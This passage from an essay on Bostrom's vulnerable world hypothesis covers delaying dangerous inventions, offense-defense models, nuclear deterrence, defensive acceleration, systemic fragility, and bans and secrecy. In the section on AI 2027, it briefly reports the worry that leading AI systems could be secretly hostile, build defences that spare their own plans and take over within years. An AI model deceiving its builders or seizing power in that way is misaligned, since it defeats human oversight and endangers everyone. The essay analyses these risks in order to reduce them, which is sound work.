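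Scientists sometimes defend risky work by saying that somebody else will do it anyway. Bostrom answers in a note that a scientist usually affects when a discovery is made, and that work with no such effect would be a waste of time. But a scientist might hope to do the work more safely than a rival would. Still, Bostrom is right that small delays can matter. If a dangerous invention arrives ten years before the defence against it, and the risk of disaster in between is 2 per cent a year, shortening the gap by a month lowers the chance of disaster by about 0.14 percentage points. A disaster that only just met his definition of devastation would kill 1.2 billion people, so shortening the gap by a month would save about 1.6 million lives on average, and shortening it by a day would save more than 50,000.

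### Protection without a shield

Anything that lowers *h* counts as protection, whether or not it blocks an attack. Sandberg describes three ways to lower *h*. Engineers can make the dangerous technology safer, as the United States did in the 1960s when it began fitting nuclear weapons with coded locks. They can leave the technology as it is and reduce the harm it does, as seat belts do. Or they can find a less dangerous substitute.

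For Type-1 vulnerabilities, in which a few people can cause mass destruction, Bostrom recommends disease monitoring, stronger public health services and better air filtration. None of these requires finding the attacker. Monitoring lets health officials notice an outbreak while it is still small. If cases double every three days, noticing the outbreak twelve days sooner means facing a sixteenth as many cases. Filters remove germs from the air even if nobody has identified them, which is useful because defenders can't know which germ an attacker will choose. Sandberg suggests vaccines against whole classes of pathogens, which have the same advantage.

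Protective measures such as filters reduce the deaths from each attack, so more attackers are needed to devastate civilization. Cutting deaths per attack tenfold lowers the probability of devastation as much as removing nine tenths of the apocalyptic residual would. Installing filters is surely easier than dissuading nine tenths of would-be mass murderers. But filters would not protect against nuclear explosions, and Bostrom thinks such protection may be impossible.

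In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful states have a reason to attack, so a technology can protect by removing that reason. The missile submarine carries some of the most destructive weapons ever built, but it protects in this sense because it is so hard to find. The alternatives were worse. Keeping bombers in the air at all times was very expensive and made accidents and unauthorized attacks more likely. Hardened missile silos could survive a strike if there were enough of them, but an arsenal that large also threatened the other side with a first strike. Road-mobile launchers, which the Soviet Union deployed in 1985, were harder to hit than silos.

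A defensive technology can make war more likely. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, gives the example of Ronald Reagan's plan to defend the United States against long-range missiles. Many analysts thought a country safe from retaliation would be more willing to strike first, and that the Soviet Union might act rashly before the defense was ready. Whether a weapon protects people also depends on facts that may be secret. If American forces could track Soviet submarines as well as an American admiral later claimed, the submarines gave less protection than strategists believed.

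A Type-2b vulnerability involves ordinary people who each do a little harm because it pays. Bostrom imagines an action that saves a person a fraction *X* of annual income but devastates civilization if half the world does it. He suspects that an *X* of less than 1 per cent would tempt half the world. Making people twice as resistant to temptation would help only if *X* lay between the old threshold for temptation and the new one. A substitute reduces *X*. If clean energy becomes cheaper than fossil fuel, for example, *X* is negative and even selfish people will switch.

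Clean energy is also the best evidence that people can deliberately change the timing of a technology. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, use low-emission technology as their model. Sandberg explains that the price of solar modules has fallen by about 20 per cent with each doubling of the total number shipped, so ten doublings reduce it to about a ninth. Lower prices increase sales, which lowers prices further, so early subsidies can have a large effect. The constant-risk formula fits this case poorly because greenhouse gases accumulate, but an earlier switch to clean energy still leaves less of them in the air.

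Changing the order of inventions does little against Type-0 vulnerabilities, in which a technology devastates civilization by accident. Gan distinguishes the risk of living with a technology, which grows with time, from the risk of taking a new step, which doesn't. Contributors to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, trace the distinction to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and give asteroids as an example of a risk that grows with time. A dangerous physics experiment is a new step, so if it has a 1 per cent chance of destroying the planet, postponing it for twenty years doesn't reduce the risk unless physicists use the time to check their calculations. Even then, Bostrom points out, a risk assessment helps only if somebody acts on it, and one cautious laboratory achieves little if careless ones follow.

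In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković suggests that settlements in space would let people test risky technologies far from civilization, though he admits this is not a near-term prospect. Distance would help if an experiment turned a remote moon into strange matter, but not if it triggered the decay of a metastable vacuum, another accident physicists have analysed, because the decay would spread at close to the speed of light. Biologists have more practical options. Sandberg mentions an American military research programme on reversing gene edits and cleaning up escaped organisms, and proposals to give engineered organisms a genetic code that keeps them from exchanging genes with the rest of nature. Such precautions could limit the damage from a mistake that nobody foresaw.

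### Clues to the colour

To delay dangerous inventions, people need some idea of which ones are dangerous before making them, which is why Bostrom gave the balls in his urn textures that are correlated with their colours. The correlation needn't be strong. If one ball in a thousand is black, and 90 per cent of black balls feel rough but only 5 per cent of the others do, someone who left every rough ball in the urn would avoid 90 per cent of the black ones. But only about one in 57 rough balls would be black, and the rest would be useful or mixed inventions that humanity had given up unnecessarily. This is a good reason to delay suspicious inventions while working on protection, and to ban only those with much clearer signs of danger.

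People can foresee the dangers of some inventions. Sandberg thinks this is easier when the danger comes from a defining feature of the technology, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly enough for people to watch its effects. Physicists could tell that a nuclear weapon would be far more destructive than a chemical one long before anybody built it, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. Research that makes a dangerous virus more transmissible is another example. Bostrom adds laser isotope separation, a method of enriching uranium that could make bomb material easier to produce. He doubts that slightly cheaper nuclear power would make up for that risk.

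Some judgments about how inventions would be used have also been badly wrong. Hiram Maxim, who invented the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s Pyotr Ufimtsev, a Soviet physicist, worked out how to keep surfaces from reflecting radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep his work secret, and American engineers translated his book and used it to design the stealth bomber. Funding committees will make mistakes too, since even Cold War censors missed the military value of research on radar.

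Even when an invention is well understood, people may disagree about whether it is protective. Bostrom warns against forms of geoengineering that would let individuals alter the climate on their own, whereas others see geoengineering as a defence against climate change. Nielsen points out that in 2002 Bostrom wanted to hasten both surveillance and superintelligence, partly because superintelligence could speed up defences against self-copying nanomachines. Nielsen objects that superintelligence might help attackers more than defenders. He suspects that what people call protective depends on what they fear at the time, which in 2002 was often nanotechnology. His examples support his advice to have independent people from different backgrounds reassess each technology regularly. They don't make differential technological development useless, since hardly anyone disputes the value of flame-retardant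 building materials.

One invention can also make another easier to reach, which Bostrom pictures as balls joined by elastic bands. Sandberg describes proposals for self-spreading vaccines that could stop diseases in wild animals before they reached humans, but the same methods could help someone design a contagious weapon. He suggests developing delivery methods that don't use viruses, which would give some of the protection without producing the dangerous knowledge.

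### A map of possible inventions

Milan Ćirković, an astronomer in Belgrade, wants to go further and map possible technologies in advance, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, which shows what each invention requires and leads to. People could then identify the black balls and choose not to develop them. He objects that Bostrom treats invention as largely random and then relies on police and governments to deal with the results.

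Ćirković answers those who find this hopelessly complicated with the example of his car. It has tens of thousands of parts, and he has no idea which one has failed, but a good mechanic does, because the mechanic has a simplified picture of which parts do what and which tend to wear out. He argues that technology should be easier to map than pure science or art because engineers develop it through steps they can explain, usually starting from something that already exists. He also points out that experts have often wrongly called things impossible, as when Orville Wright said that no aeroplane would ever fly from New York to Paris.

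The comparison with mechanics is of limited help, because they learned which parts fail from thousands of broken cars, and nobody has seen a civilization destroyed by a black ball. In 1933, the expert to consult was Rutherford, who called nuclear energy moonshine. A map drawn in 1931 would have omitted the neutron, which James Chadwick discovered only in 1932. We also can't infer how often pessimists were right from examples of experts who were too pessimistic. A partial map is still realistic, since forecasters already chart particular industries. It would be most reliable close to existing technology and least reliable where an entirely new kind of danger might lie.

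If mapping succeeded, the map itself might be dangerous. Ćirković does not discuss this problem, but he illustrates his proposal with a novel by Karl Schroeder in which a character searches a database of every human technology and can find all the inventions that any given one requires. A terrorist would want the same database. Bostrom warns in a note that risk assessment can increase risk by producing dangerous information. Even arguing about secrecy may have backfired when scientists publicly debated whether to publish certain results on avian flu, because the controversy probably drew more attention to the results than quiet publication would have.

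The danger of sharing an entry on the map depends on what else an attacker needs. Knowing that a bomb requires enriched uranium doesn't help much without the uranium. In "easy nukes", knowing the words "glass, metal and a battery" would give an attacker most of what they need. So the map would be most dangerous to share for the Type-1 inventions that people most need warning about, and it would be hard to keep secret if hundreds of specialists had to work on it. For a Type-2b danger, publicity mostly helps, because governments and consumers can't change course without knowing why. The mappers could also publish what protection is missing, such as filters for public buildings, without describing the attacks it would guard against. This would guide funders well enough, but it would do less to persuade scientists to abandon a line of research.

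### Getting protection built and used

Predicting when technologies will arrive is of little use to people who can't change the dates. Sandberg estimates that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each brought their goal forward by a decade or more, but both were products of national rivalry and consumed a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. Progress is cheaper to speed up in neglected, unglamorous fields where engineers already have a working technology to improve. Protective projects also have an advantage over bans because they don't need everyone's consent. Just as one person is enough to reveal a secret, one funder can be enough to start a protective project. If each of ten funders has an independent 20 per cent chance of recognising a good project, the chance that at least one will pay for it is 89 per cent.

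Slowing a technology down is harder, though Nielsen thinks Bostrom dismisses the idea too quickly. Opposition to nuclear power made some kinds of reactor so expensive to develop that engineers have hardly explored them, even without a law against doing so. The Dutch company ASML has a near-monopoly on the most advanced machines for printing computer chips, and the United States has pressed it to restrict sales to China. Nielsen guesses that copying its machines could take well over a decade.

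People also have to be willing to buy and use protection. Nielsen argues that markets supply safety well when customers can see the danger and bear it themselves. Three Comets, the first commercial jet airliners, crashed within a year. The Comet never recovered, and rival manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft. Markets do much worse when the harm is delayed, hard to measure or spread over everyone. Refrigerator makers replaced ammonia, which could poison the household, with chlorofluorocarbons, which were safer in the kitchen but damaged the ozone layer. Someone who buys air filters to guard against a possible pandemic likewise gets only a small part of the benefit, so governments will probably have to pay for filters or make them compulsory. Even compulsion may not be enough. The American military resented the coded locks on its nuclear weapons, and according to one account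 Sandberg cites, officers may have set the codes to all zeros.

Encryption that can withstand quantum computers is the best current example of a protection developed before the threat. Large quantum computers would break nearly all the encryption now in use, and cryptographers have known this long enough to develop replacements. But spies can record messages today and decode them once they have such a computer, so a secret that must last twenty years needs the new encryption twenty years before then.

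The period of vulnerability ends when enough people are using the protective technology, which may be long after somebody invents it. If some never adopt it, part of the risk remains. Suppose a dangerous technology creates a 2 per cent yearly risk of disaster, and protection arrives four years later but only cuts the risk to 0.2 per cent, because some countries haven't installed it. The chance of disaster over a century is then about 24 per cent, and most of that comes from the ninety-six years after the protection arrives.

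## When protection never catches up

Filters and vaccines can shorten a period of vulnerability only if somebody can invent them. Bostrom concedes that differential technological development "does not on its own offer a solution" for vulnerabilities that persist over long periods. He says they can persist because adequate protection is much harder to develop than the destructive technology, or because destruction has the advantage even at technological maturity, when people control nature about as well as anyone ever could.

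The words "on its own" matter, since people could still use a delay to build something else that contains the danger.

### In time, late or never

Protection against a dangerous invention may arrive before it, some years after it, or never. The definition of a black ball allows for a defence, though people who discuss the hypothesis often treat any black ball as a danger without one. Suppose somebody could make a germ that kills billions, and a vaccine against it would take ten years of work that nobody is paying for. The germ would be a black ball, but a government that funded the vaccine early enough would be safe from it. The principle of differential technological development fails only if protection never comes or comes too late to help.

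The constant-risk formula, *P* = 1 − exp(−*hG*), gives the chance of disaster over a gap of *G* years at a yearly risk *h*. If protection never arrives, the gap lasts until whatever date we stop counting. For a yearly risk of 2 per cent, the table gives the chance of disaster within a century, both with no delay and if people delay the danger by ten years without changing the date of the protection.

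| Protection arrives | Danger on time | Danger ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years after the danger | 18% | 0% |
| 50 years after the danger | 63% | 55% |
| Never | 86% | 83% |

The same ten-year delay removes all the risk in the first row and almost none in the last. The middle row corresponds to Bostrom's first condition, where protection is possible but much harder than destruction, and it is closer to the last row than to the first.

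Without protection, a 2 per cent annual risk of disaster means an average wait of fifty years. Delaying this risk by ten years raises the average to sixty, but improves civilization's chance of lasting five centuries only from about one in 22,000 to one in 18,000.

Lowering the yearly risk helps much more, but any constant risk makes disaster nearly certain given enough time. At 0.2 per cent a year, the chance of disaster is 18 per cent over a century and 86 per cent over a thousand years. People have a real chance of surviving indefinitely only if they keep lowering the risk quickly. If it starts at 2 per cent a year and halves every twenty years, the cumulative hazard never exceeds about 0.58, so the chance of disaster ever happening is 44 per cent. If the risk falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/(1 + *t*/10) after *t* years, the chance is only 38 per cent in the first century, but the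 cumulative hazard grows without limit and disaster is eventually certain.

Delay is more valuable when the risk halves every twenty years, provided people use the time to get better at managing the danger. A ten-year delay used this way would lower the starting risk to 1.4 per cent and the chance of ever having the disaster from 44 per cent to about a third.

### Why missile defence hasn't closed the nuclear danger

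Bostrom gives nuclear weapons as a possible example of a permanent vulnerability. The obvious defense to try is shooting down the missiles that carry them.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, use a simple model of missile defence from a textbook on combat. An attacker fires *A* missiles at a warship, and the defender fires *D* interceptors, dividing them evenly among the missiles. Each interceptor destroys its missile with probability *P*, and each surviving missile hits the ship with probability *Q*. The expected number of hits is

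*Q* × *A* × (1 − *P*)^(*D*/*A*).

Suppose each interceptor works 80 per cent of the time and every surviving missile hits. Against 100 missiles, the defender needs three interceptors for each, or 300 in total, to bring expected hits below one, to 0.8. If both sides then have ten times as many missiles and interceptors, expected hits also rise tenfold, to eight. To bring them back below one, the defender needs five interceptors for each of the 1,000 missiles, or 5,000 in total. The defender therefore has to buy almost seventeen times as many interceptors when the attacker buys ten times as many missiles.

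Defending a country differs from defending a warship. A country's defenders can ignore a warhead that is going to land in an empty desert, but they have many cities to protect, and one hit can destroy a city. The defence doesn't have to be perfect, though, to prevent devastation as Bostrom defines it. If eight warheads out of 1,000 got through and each killed a million people, the eight million deaths would be horrific but far below his threshold of 1.2 billion. So a defence that worked as well as the formula assumes could close the vulnerability, at least until the attacker responded.

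The attacker can respond by building more missiles. If the defender needs five interceptors for each missile, the defender can keep up only if an interceptor costs less than a fifth as much as a missile. Cheap decoys make the defender's position worse. The formula also holds only if interceptors fail independently, but a decoy that fools one will probably fool the next four. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the attacker has found a trick that defeats the whole system, the expected number of hits from 1,000 missiles is at least 100, however many interceptors the defender buys.

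### What deterrence has done instead

The superpowers came to rely on the threat of retaliation. Deterrence gives governments a reason not to fire nuclear missiles, but can't stop them after launch. It has also been expensive. Bostrom cites an estimate that the United States alone spent $5.8 trillion, in 1996 dollars, on the Cold War nuclear arms race, though he allows that nuclear weapons may have saved money by reducing spending on other forces.

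Deterrence also depends on who holds the weapons. Bostrom notes that during the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, the plotters had all three briefcases used to authorize a Soviet nuclear launch. They turned out not to want a nuclear war. In the "easy nukes" scenario, some of the people with the weapons wouldn't care about being punished.

We can't easily judge how well deterrence has worked from the absence of nuclear war. President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at between a third and a half. Lundgren put the odds of avoiding nuclear war at less than even. If we spread that risk over the 42 years from the first Soviet nuclear test to the end of the Soviet Union, it averages at least 1.6 per cent a year. Waltz and Mueller's more relaxed view might imply 0.1 per cent a year.

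If the risk of nuclear war had been 2 per cent a year since 1949, the chance of reaching 2026 without one would have been about 21 per cent. At 0.1 per cent a year, it would have been 93 per cent. Someone who initially thought the two figures equally likely should now be about 80 per cent confident in the lower one. That still leaves a one-in-five chance that the risk is 2 per cent a year, which is high enough that a nuclear war would probably destroy the world within a century.

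Inventions such as the missile submarine have made deterrence more reliable, so differential technological development can lower the yearly risk of nuclear war even if nobody ever invents a defense against nuclear weapons. The improvement lasts only as long as governments maintain it.

### When investment favours the defender

Missile defence may be an unusually bad case. Garfinkel and Dafoe ask what happens more generally when attackers and defenders both invest more. They model a conflict with a function *F*(*A*, *D*) that gives the attacker's expected success when the attacker invests *A* and the defender invests *D*, then increase both investments in the same proportion.

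A wall along half of a country's border achieves little, because an invader can go around it. With twice the budget, the country can close the gap, so the second half of the wall is worth far more than the first. Before the Second World War, France fortified part of its eastern border but didn't extend the Maginot Line along its border with Belgium, partly because of the cost, and Germany took advantage of the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done notably better if both countries had spent twice as much.

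Their model of an invasion illustrates the same point. The attacker may strike at any of *N* points, can usefully put no more than *M* units of force at any one of them, and needs *B* times the defender's local force to break through. Since the defender doesn't know where the attack will come, his best option is to spread his forces evenly, while the attacker concentrates on as few points as possible. Suppose *N* is 10, *M* is 1, *B* is 2, and both sides have equal forces. With one unit each, the attacker puts his whole unit at one point, faces a tenth of a unit there, and gets 0.8 of a unit through. With three units each, he gets 1.2 through. With five, the defender has half a unit at every point, which is enough to stop a full unit, so nothing gets through.

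A second model concerns software flaws. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, and the attacker and the defender search for them separately and at random. The attacker finds *A* flaws and the defender finds *D*. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender hasn't found it, so the expected number of usable flaws is *A*(*N* − *D*)/*N*. If there are ten flaws, the attacker has 0.9 usable flaws on average when each side finds one, 2.5 when each finds five, 0.9 again when each finds nine, and none when each finds all ten.

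In both models, more spending helps the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern:

- A fully defended point is safe.
- With enough money, the defender can fully defend every point.
- At lower levels of spending, the attacker can find gaps.
- The attack as a whole succeeds if it succeeds at some point and fails if it fails at all of them.

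Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets the second condition. If a ship were surrounded by enough interceptors to block every path, the interceptors would get in one another's way and destroy one another. They think defensive drones might do better, because drones can hover, coordinate and attack several targets in turn, but consider this far from certain.

They left biological attacks for later work, but their conditions are useful here too. If the points to defend are rooms, a rich society could in principle put good filters in all of them, but if they are possible germs that each need a separate vaccine, the defender will never finish. "Easy nukes" fails the first condition, because no amount of spending on a city's buildings will protect them from a bomb in the next street.

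A state that gradually improves its defences might make matters worse before it makes them better. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage. They do worst when attack has an intermediate advantage, because they need heavy armaments to deter each other, and any wars are large. When attack has a very large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and less damaging. That doesn't hold for weapons that can devastate civilization in an afternoon, because even a short war would be catastrophic.

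### Armouring the sheep

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, thinks people should respond to the hypothesis mainly by making the world harder to damage. He wants defence to do more to "armor the sheep" and less to hunt down all the wolves. He complains that people who discuss the hypothesis often assume that only a dominant power watching everyone could prevent disaster. *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) sets out this view in reply to a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, in which developers build superhuman AI by 2027 and it may kill everyone by 2030.

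He has two objections to that solution. First, in a world without a dominant power, a state that tried to become one would frighten its rivals into arming themselves. Second, a powerful AI could take over a central system of defence and use it to attack, whereas filters in a million separate buildings would be much harder to turn against the people inside them.

Buterin calls his programme defensive acceleration. *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI* (Wiblin and Harris, 2024) lists better fortifications, vaccine platforms and the satellite internet service Starlink among the technologies he wants to speed up. He responds to the worry that such things take decades to install by arguing that whatever makes attackers so productive should also make builders productive. If the most powerful AI in the world can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, he argues,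 the second most powerful can fit sensors, lamps and filters in our buildings by then.

His case is especially strong for contagious diseases, because protection against them doesn't have to be perfect. If each infected person would normally infect three others, an outbreak shrinks once people block more than two thirds of transmission. If each would infect ten, they have to block more than nine tenths. A society can also spend thousands of times as much on filters as any terrorist group can spend on germs. This argument would not apply to an organism that also spread through soil, water and animals, as mirror bacteria (hypothetical bacteria built from mirror-image molecules) might.

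Kokotajlo agrees that armour is preferable where there is a choice, but objects in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) that sometimes there isn't one. We deal with murder, for example, by hunting down murderers, because giving everyone body armour wouldn't be feasible. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks armour is always the answer, but it is weaker support for hunting, since police usually catch a murderer after the murder, and societies survive the murders they fail to prevent. Catching the culprit afterwards or tolerating some failures wouldn't be good enough against somebody with a germ that could kill billions.

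Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, raises a different problem in the same discussion. He asks why nobody had already built an AI to talk people out of delusions that other AI systems had encouraged. He also notes that Covid-19 did not lead governments to end laboratory work that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone invest massively in defences. His examples suggest that protection will be late even when it is possible. Money and better institutions could fix that, though Yudkowsky clearly doesn't expect them to.

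In the AI 2027 scenario, protection also depends on who builds the defences. Kokotajlo worries that if the leading AI systems were secretly hostile, they could produce impressive defences against everything except their own plans. He also fears that even a trustworthy AI would lose if it were six months behind. Tom Davidson, another participant, replies that six months seems manageable, since an AI takeover would take years of building. They disagree about the length of the gap and the loyalty of the builders, which leaves open whether attack or defence would win between equally matched sides.

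Buterin doesn't rely entirely on protective technology. According to Bitcoinist, a cryptocurrency news site, he has considered cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if AI seemed to be getting out of control. He admits that getting the world to agree would take hard work.

### Can history tell us who wins?

A more general argument for optimism is that the balance between attack and defence has rarely changed much, despite enormous changes in technology. Attackers and defenders draw on the same science. Better rockets and guidance systems, for example, improve both missiles and interceptors. So we might expect the next invention to leave the balance roughly unchanged.

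Most research on the balance between offense and defense concerns states trying to capture territory. A stable balance between the French and German armies is weak evidence about whether people could protect themselves from one biologist who releases an airborne pathogen. Even in land warfare, the balance has sometimes shifted a long way. Machine guns and barbed wire helped defenders so much that the First World War badly surprised the European powers.

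Even a constant balance becomes more dangerous as weapons become more powerful. One attack in twenty might succeed both before and after some invention, but a successful attack might kill ten people before it and a million after. Speeding up both sides equally can also change the balance. If officials take six days to respond to an outbreak that doubles every three days, it will be four times as large when they act. If it doubles every day and they still take six days, it will be 64 times as large.

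Suppose we set all this aside and grant the optimist that defence eventually caught up with each of fifty earlier weapons. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to extrapolate from such a record, starts by treating every possible long-run success rate as equally likely. It then gives a chance of 51/(51 + *n*) that defence will also catch up with all of the next *n* weapons. That chance is 98 per cent for the next weapon but only about even for the next fifty. One failure is enough for the hypothesis to hold, and nuclear weapons may already be one.

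The record is also a poor sample, because it contains only inventions that people survived. Like the run of white balls from the urn, it is weak evidence about entirely new kinds of invention.

The best evidence that defence wins at technological maturity would come from limits that no invention could overcome. Encryption comes close to providing such a limit, because adding one bit to a key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, while the owner does almost no extra work. Better computers help both sides, but the owner can always choose a longer key. This assumes the attacker has no shortcut, which mathematicians have not proved for the encryption in everyday use.

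Similar reasoning about nuclear weapons favours the attacker. Fission releases millions of times more energy per atom than the chemical bonds that hold a wall together, so no building material will ever withstand a bomb that goes off beside it. Defenders have to keep the bomb away, disperse, or go deep underground. A general proof that defence wins would have to cover every possible weapon, including those that depend on undiscovered physics. The world would be permanently vulnerable if defence could never catch up with even one weapon, provided that weapon was destructive enough and people remained able to use it.

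A proof that defence wins at technological maturity wouldn't guarantee people's safety, because maturity might be centuries away. If the risk of catastrophe were 2 per cent a year, people would have about a 2 per cent chance of surviving two centuries.

### Danger without a black ball

All of this assumes a particular dangerous invention that people could delay. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, Manheim suggests that civilization could also collapse as useful inventions accumulate. He hypothesizes that if technological development continues indefinitely, systems will become so fragile that a shock big enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain. He presents this as a fifth possibility alongside Bostrom's four types.

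The simplest version is a system that stops working if any one of its parts fails. The calculation is the same as for a secret that many people share. If each part has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of failing in a given year, the chance that the system fails is about 10 per cent with 100 parts and 63 per cent with 1,000. Giving every part an independent backup would reduce the 63 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, but if each backup has the same hidden flaw as the original, the backups may not reduce the risk at all.

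Manheim thinks modern economies have too few independent backups. A farm once depended on a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and it could often borrow from its neighbours. Farms now rely on satellites, computer chips and distant servers, so many farms can fail at once. When the 2011 tsunami in Japan shut down one factory, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint had been buying pigment from it. Several species in an ecosystem often fill the same role, but software engineers try to remove duplicate code because it is harder to maintain.

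Companies have too little reason to fix this. A company that goes bankrupt loses only what it has, even if its failure brings down others, so it will spend less on reliability than society would want. Moderate spending might even make the eventual collapse worse. If failures are rare, people have time to build more on top of a weak system before they learn that it is weak, and by then they may have thrown away the older equipment and forgotten how to use it.

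Manheim says his hypothesis fails if important new technologies favour robustness, if resources become so abundant that people can easily keep backups, or if engineers learn to find hidden weaknesses before they cause trouble. Collapse also requires that people can't go back to simpler systems and that failures either spread or have a common cause. These requirements are plausible, but most of his examples are disruptions from which people recovered. The pigment shortage also revealed a weakness that carmakers hadn't known about, and people may learn from many such small failures. Manheim doesn't think the risk is critical yet.

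If Manheim is right, there is no single technology to slow down. The other half of differential technological development still applies, and he recommends investing more in technologies that make systems resilient. Fragility is also a concern for the protective technologies Buterin favours. Starlink can keep people connected when their cables fail, but if everyone gives up their cables, it becomes another single point of failure.

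Manheim thinks restricting technology and strengthening global governance could both reduce the danger. Preventive policing would not, because nobody involved is trying to do harm. A dairy farmer who moves all his records to an online service is only trying to save time. If the service fails, he may not know how much feed he has or what he usually orders, and his cows may go hungry. A paper copy would solve the problem, but he would have to keep it up to date for all the years the service worked.

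## Bans, secrecy and restricted access

If protection against a dangerous invention may never arrive, people can try not to make the invention, or try to keep it from anyone who would misuse it. Bostrom considers several ways of doing this before turning to preventive policing and global governance. He settles on those two largely because he finds the alternatives inadequate, so his case depends on how well he rules them out.

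Bostrom wants a general solution, one that would stabilize the world whatever comes out of the urn. A remedy fails that test if there is even one plausible black ball it can't handle. He still recommends several of the remedies that fail, because they offer partial protection. In biotechnology, he suggests background checks on laboratory staff, licences for amateur biologists and better tracking of key materials. He would also rather have a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order than let anybody buy a machine that makes it. He warns that such measures cover only some scenarios and may work only for a while.

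### Stopping research in general

A complete halt to research would leave every undiscovered black ball in the urn. Bostrom thinks this is hopeless. He counts ideas and institutions as technology, so a halt would have to end almost all inventive activity everywhere. He would also regard the resulting permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe in its own right. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might not call it an existential catastrophe, but a halt would still deprive those people of new medicines.

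A halt would also leave existing dangers in place. Countries would keep their nuclear weapons, and nobody would be working on protection against them. To enforce the halt, governments would have to monitor laboratories and workshops in every country, including countries that did not want to take part. They would need much of the policing and global governance that the halt was supposed to make unnecessary.

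### Giving up particular inventions

Giving up a single line of research is a far smaller sacrifice than halting technological development altogether, and it can help with any type of vulnerability if people recognise the danger in time. Physicists can refuse to run an experiment that might destroy the planet (Type-0), and biologists can decline to develop a technique that would let anyone start a plague (Type-1). A weapon that rewards a first strike (Type-2a) is harder to give up, because each government has to trust the others to do the same. In Type-2b cases, people would have to give up something that most of them want to use.

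Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, cite the Geneva Protocol and the later Biological Weapons Convention as examples of governments agreeing on restraint. The protocol banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, and the convention prohibits countries from developing biological weapons. The Soviet Union joined the convention but kept a secret programme. In 1979 anthrax killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk. According to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, officials blamed contaminated meat, but investigators later linked the outbreak to an accidental release from a military weapons programme. The convention may well have kept other countries from starting programmes, which matters a great deal if each programme adds a little risk but would be much less reassuring if one programme were enough to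 devastate civilization.

A government can refuse to fund research more easily than it can forbid it. In July 2026 the United States adopted a new policy on high-risk research in the life sciences. According to the health department's summary, relayed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, researchers, their institutions and federal agencies must identify and manage the most dangerous projects before the government funds them. They must judge a project by its possible consequences, not only by whether it uses a pathogen on a fixed list. This should catch more unfamiliar dangers, but it also leaves more to their judgment. The policy does little about scientists who can find funding elsewhere.

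### Keeping the knowledge secret

Bostrom uses the term "information hazard" for a risk that comes from spreading true information. Secrecy helps mainly with Type-1 vulnerabilities, and only when would-be attackers are held back by a lack of knowledge. It can also delay an arms race between states, as long as their scientists don't make the same discovery. Secrecy usually does harm in the case of Type-2b vulnerabilities.

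Even a secret that nobody leaks can be lost to rediscovery, so Bostrom calls censorship "at best a stopgap measure".

Secrecy also has drawbacks, which Bostrom discusses in a note. Openness lets more people work on countermeasures, and a government that justifies drastic measures with secret evidence is hard to hold to account. In the late 1970s the American magazine *The Progressive* published secrets about the hydrogen bomb despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. Howard Morland, who wrote the article, argued that secrecy helped the nuclear establishment carry on as usual. His article did not enable private citizens to build hydrogen bombs, because they still couldn't get the fissile material.

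A stopgap can be enough if defenders need only a little time. In October 2025, researchers reported in *Science* that the software DNA suppliers use to spot dangerous orders could miss some AI-redesigned protein sequences. They tested this only on computers and did not show that the redesigned proteins would be dangerous. The screening companies had shipped fixes before the paper appeared, according to Hindustan Times. Delaying publication was useful because a fix existed and only a limited number of suppliers had to install it.

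### Materials, punishment and caution

Restricting materials and instruments works when an attacker needs something rare, such as fissile material, and it also slows the spread of nuclear weapons to more states. It fails when the ingredients are already widely available, as in the "easy nukes" scenario, or when too much of the economy depends on them. The economy depends heavily on fossil fuels, for example, so rationing them is a slow and unpopular way to deal with a Type-2b danger. Hersman and Nelson add that advanced AI could help people evade export controls, which would weaken restrictions that now work.

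Governments could also threaten attackers with punishment. Bostrom objects that some people would attack even if they were certain to be caught. His estimate of one person in a million includes only such people, so harsher sentences would not lower it. Harsher sentences would still deter extortionists and others with something to lose. Punishment works better against Type-2b dangers, because governments can fine polluters afterwards and can tolerate missing a few. Between states, deterrence fails in "safe first strike", where the victim can't retaliate. After a biological attack, the victim may not know whom to retaliate against.

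More caution helps mainly with Type-0 accidents. It does almost nothing about a Type-1 danger, because a careful scientist has no control over a malicious one. Similarly, one careful driver makes no measurable difference to the climate, and a government that waits in an arms race may lose to one that doesn't.

Bostrom considers these remedies one at a time and sets them aside as insufficient, but combining them could have a large effect. If secrecy and restricted materials each cut the number of successful attackers tenfold, together they would cut it a hundredfold. Under Bostrom's log-uniform prior, which spans six orders of magnitude, that would lower the probability of devastation by about 33 percentage points.

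The calculation assumes that one measure still works when the other fails. In "easy nukes", both fail because the bomb is a simple arrangement of common objects. Bostrom is therefore right that no combination of these remedies would stop every black ball in the urn. He doesn't show that they would fail against most of them, and nobody knows enough about the urn's contents to say whether they would.

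### Mirror bacteria

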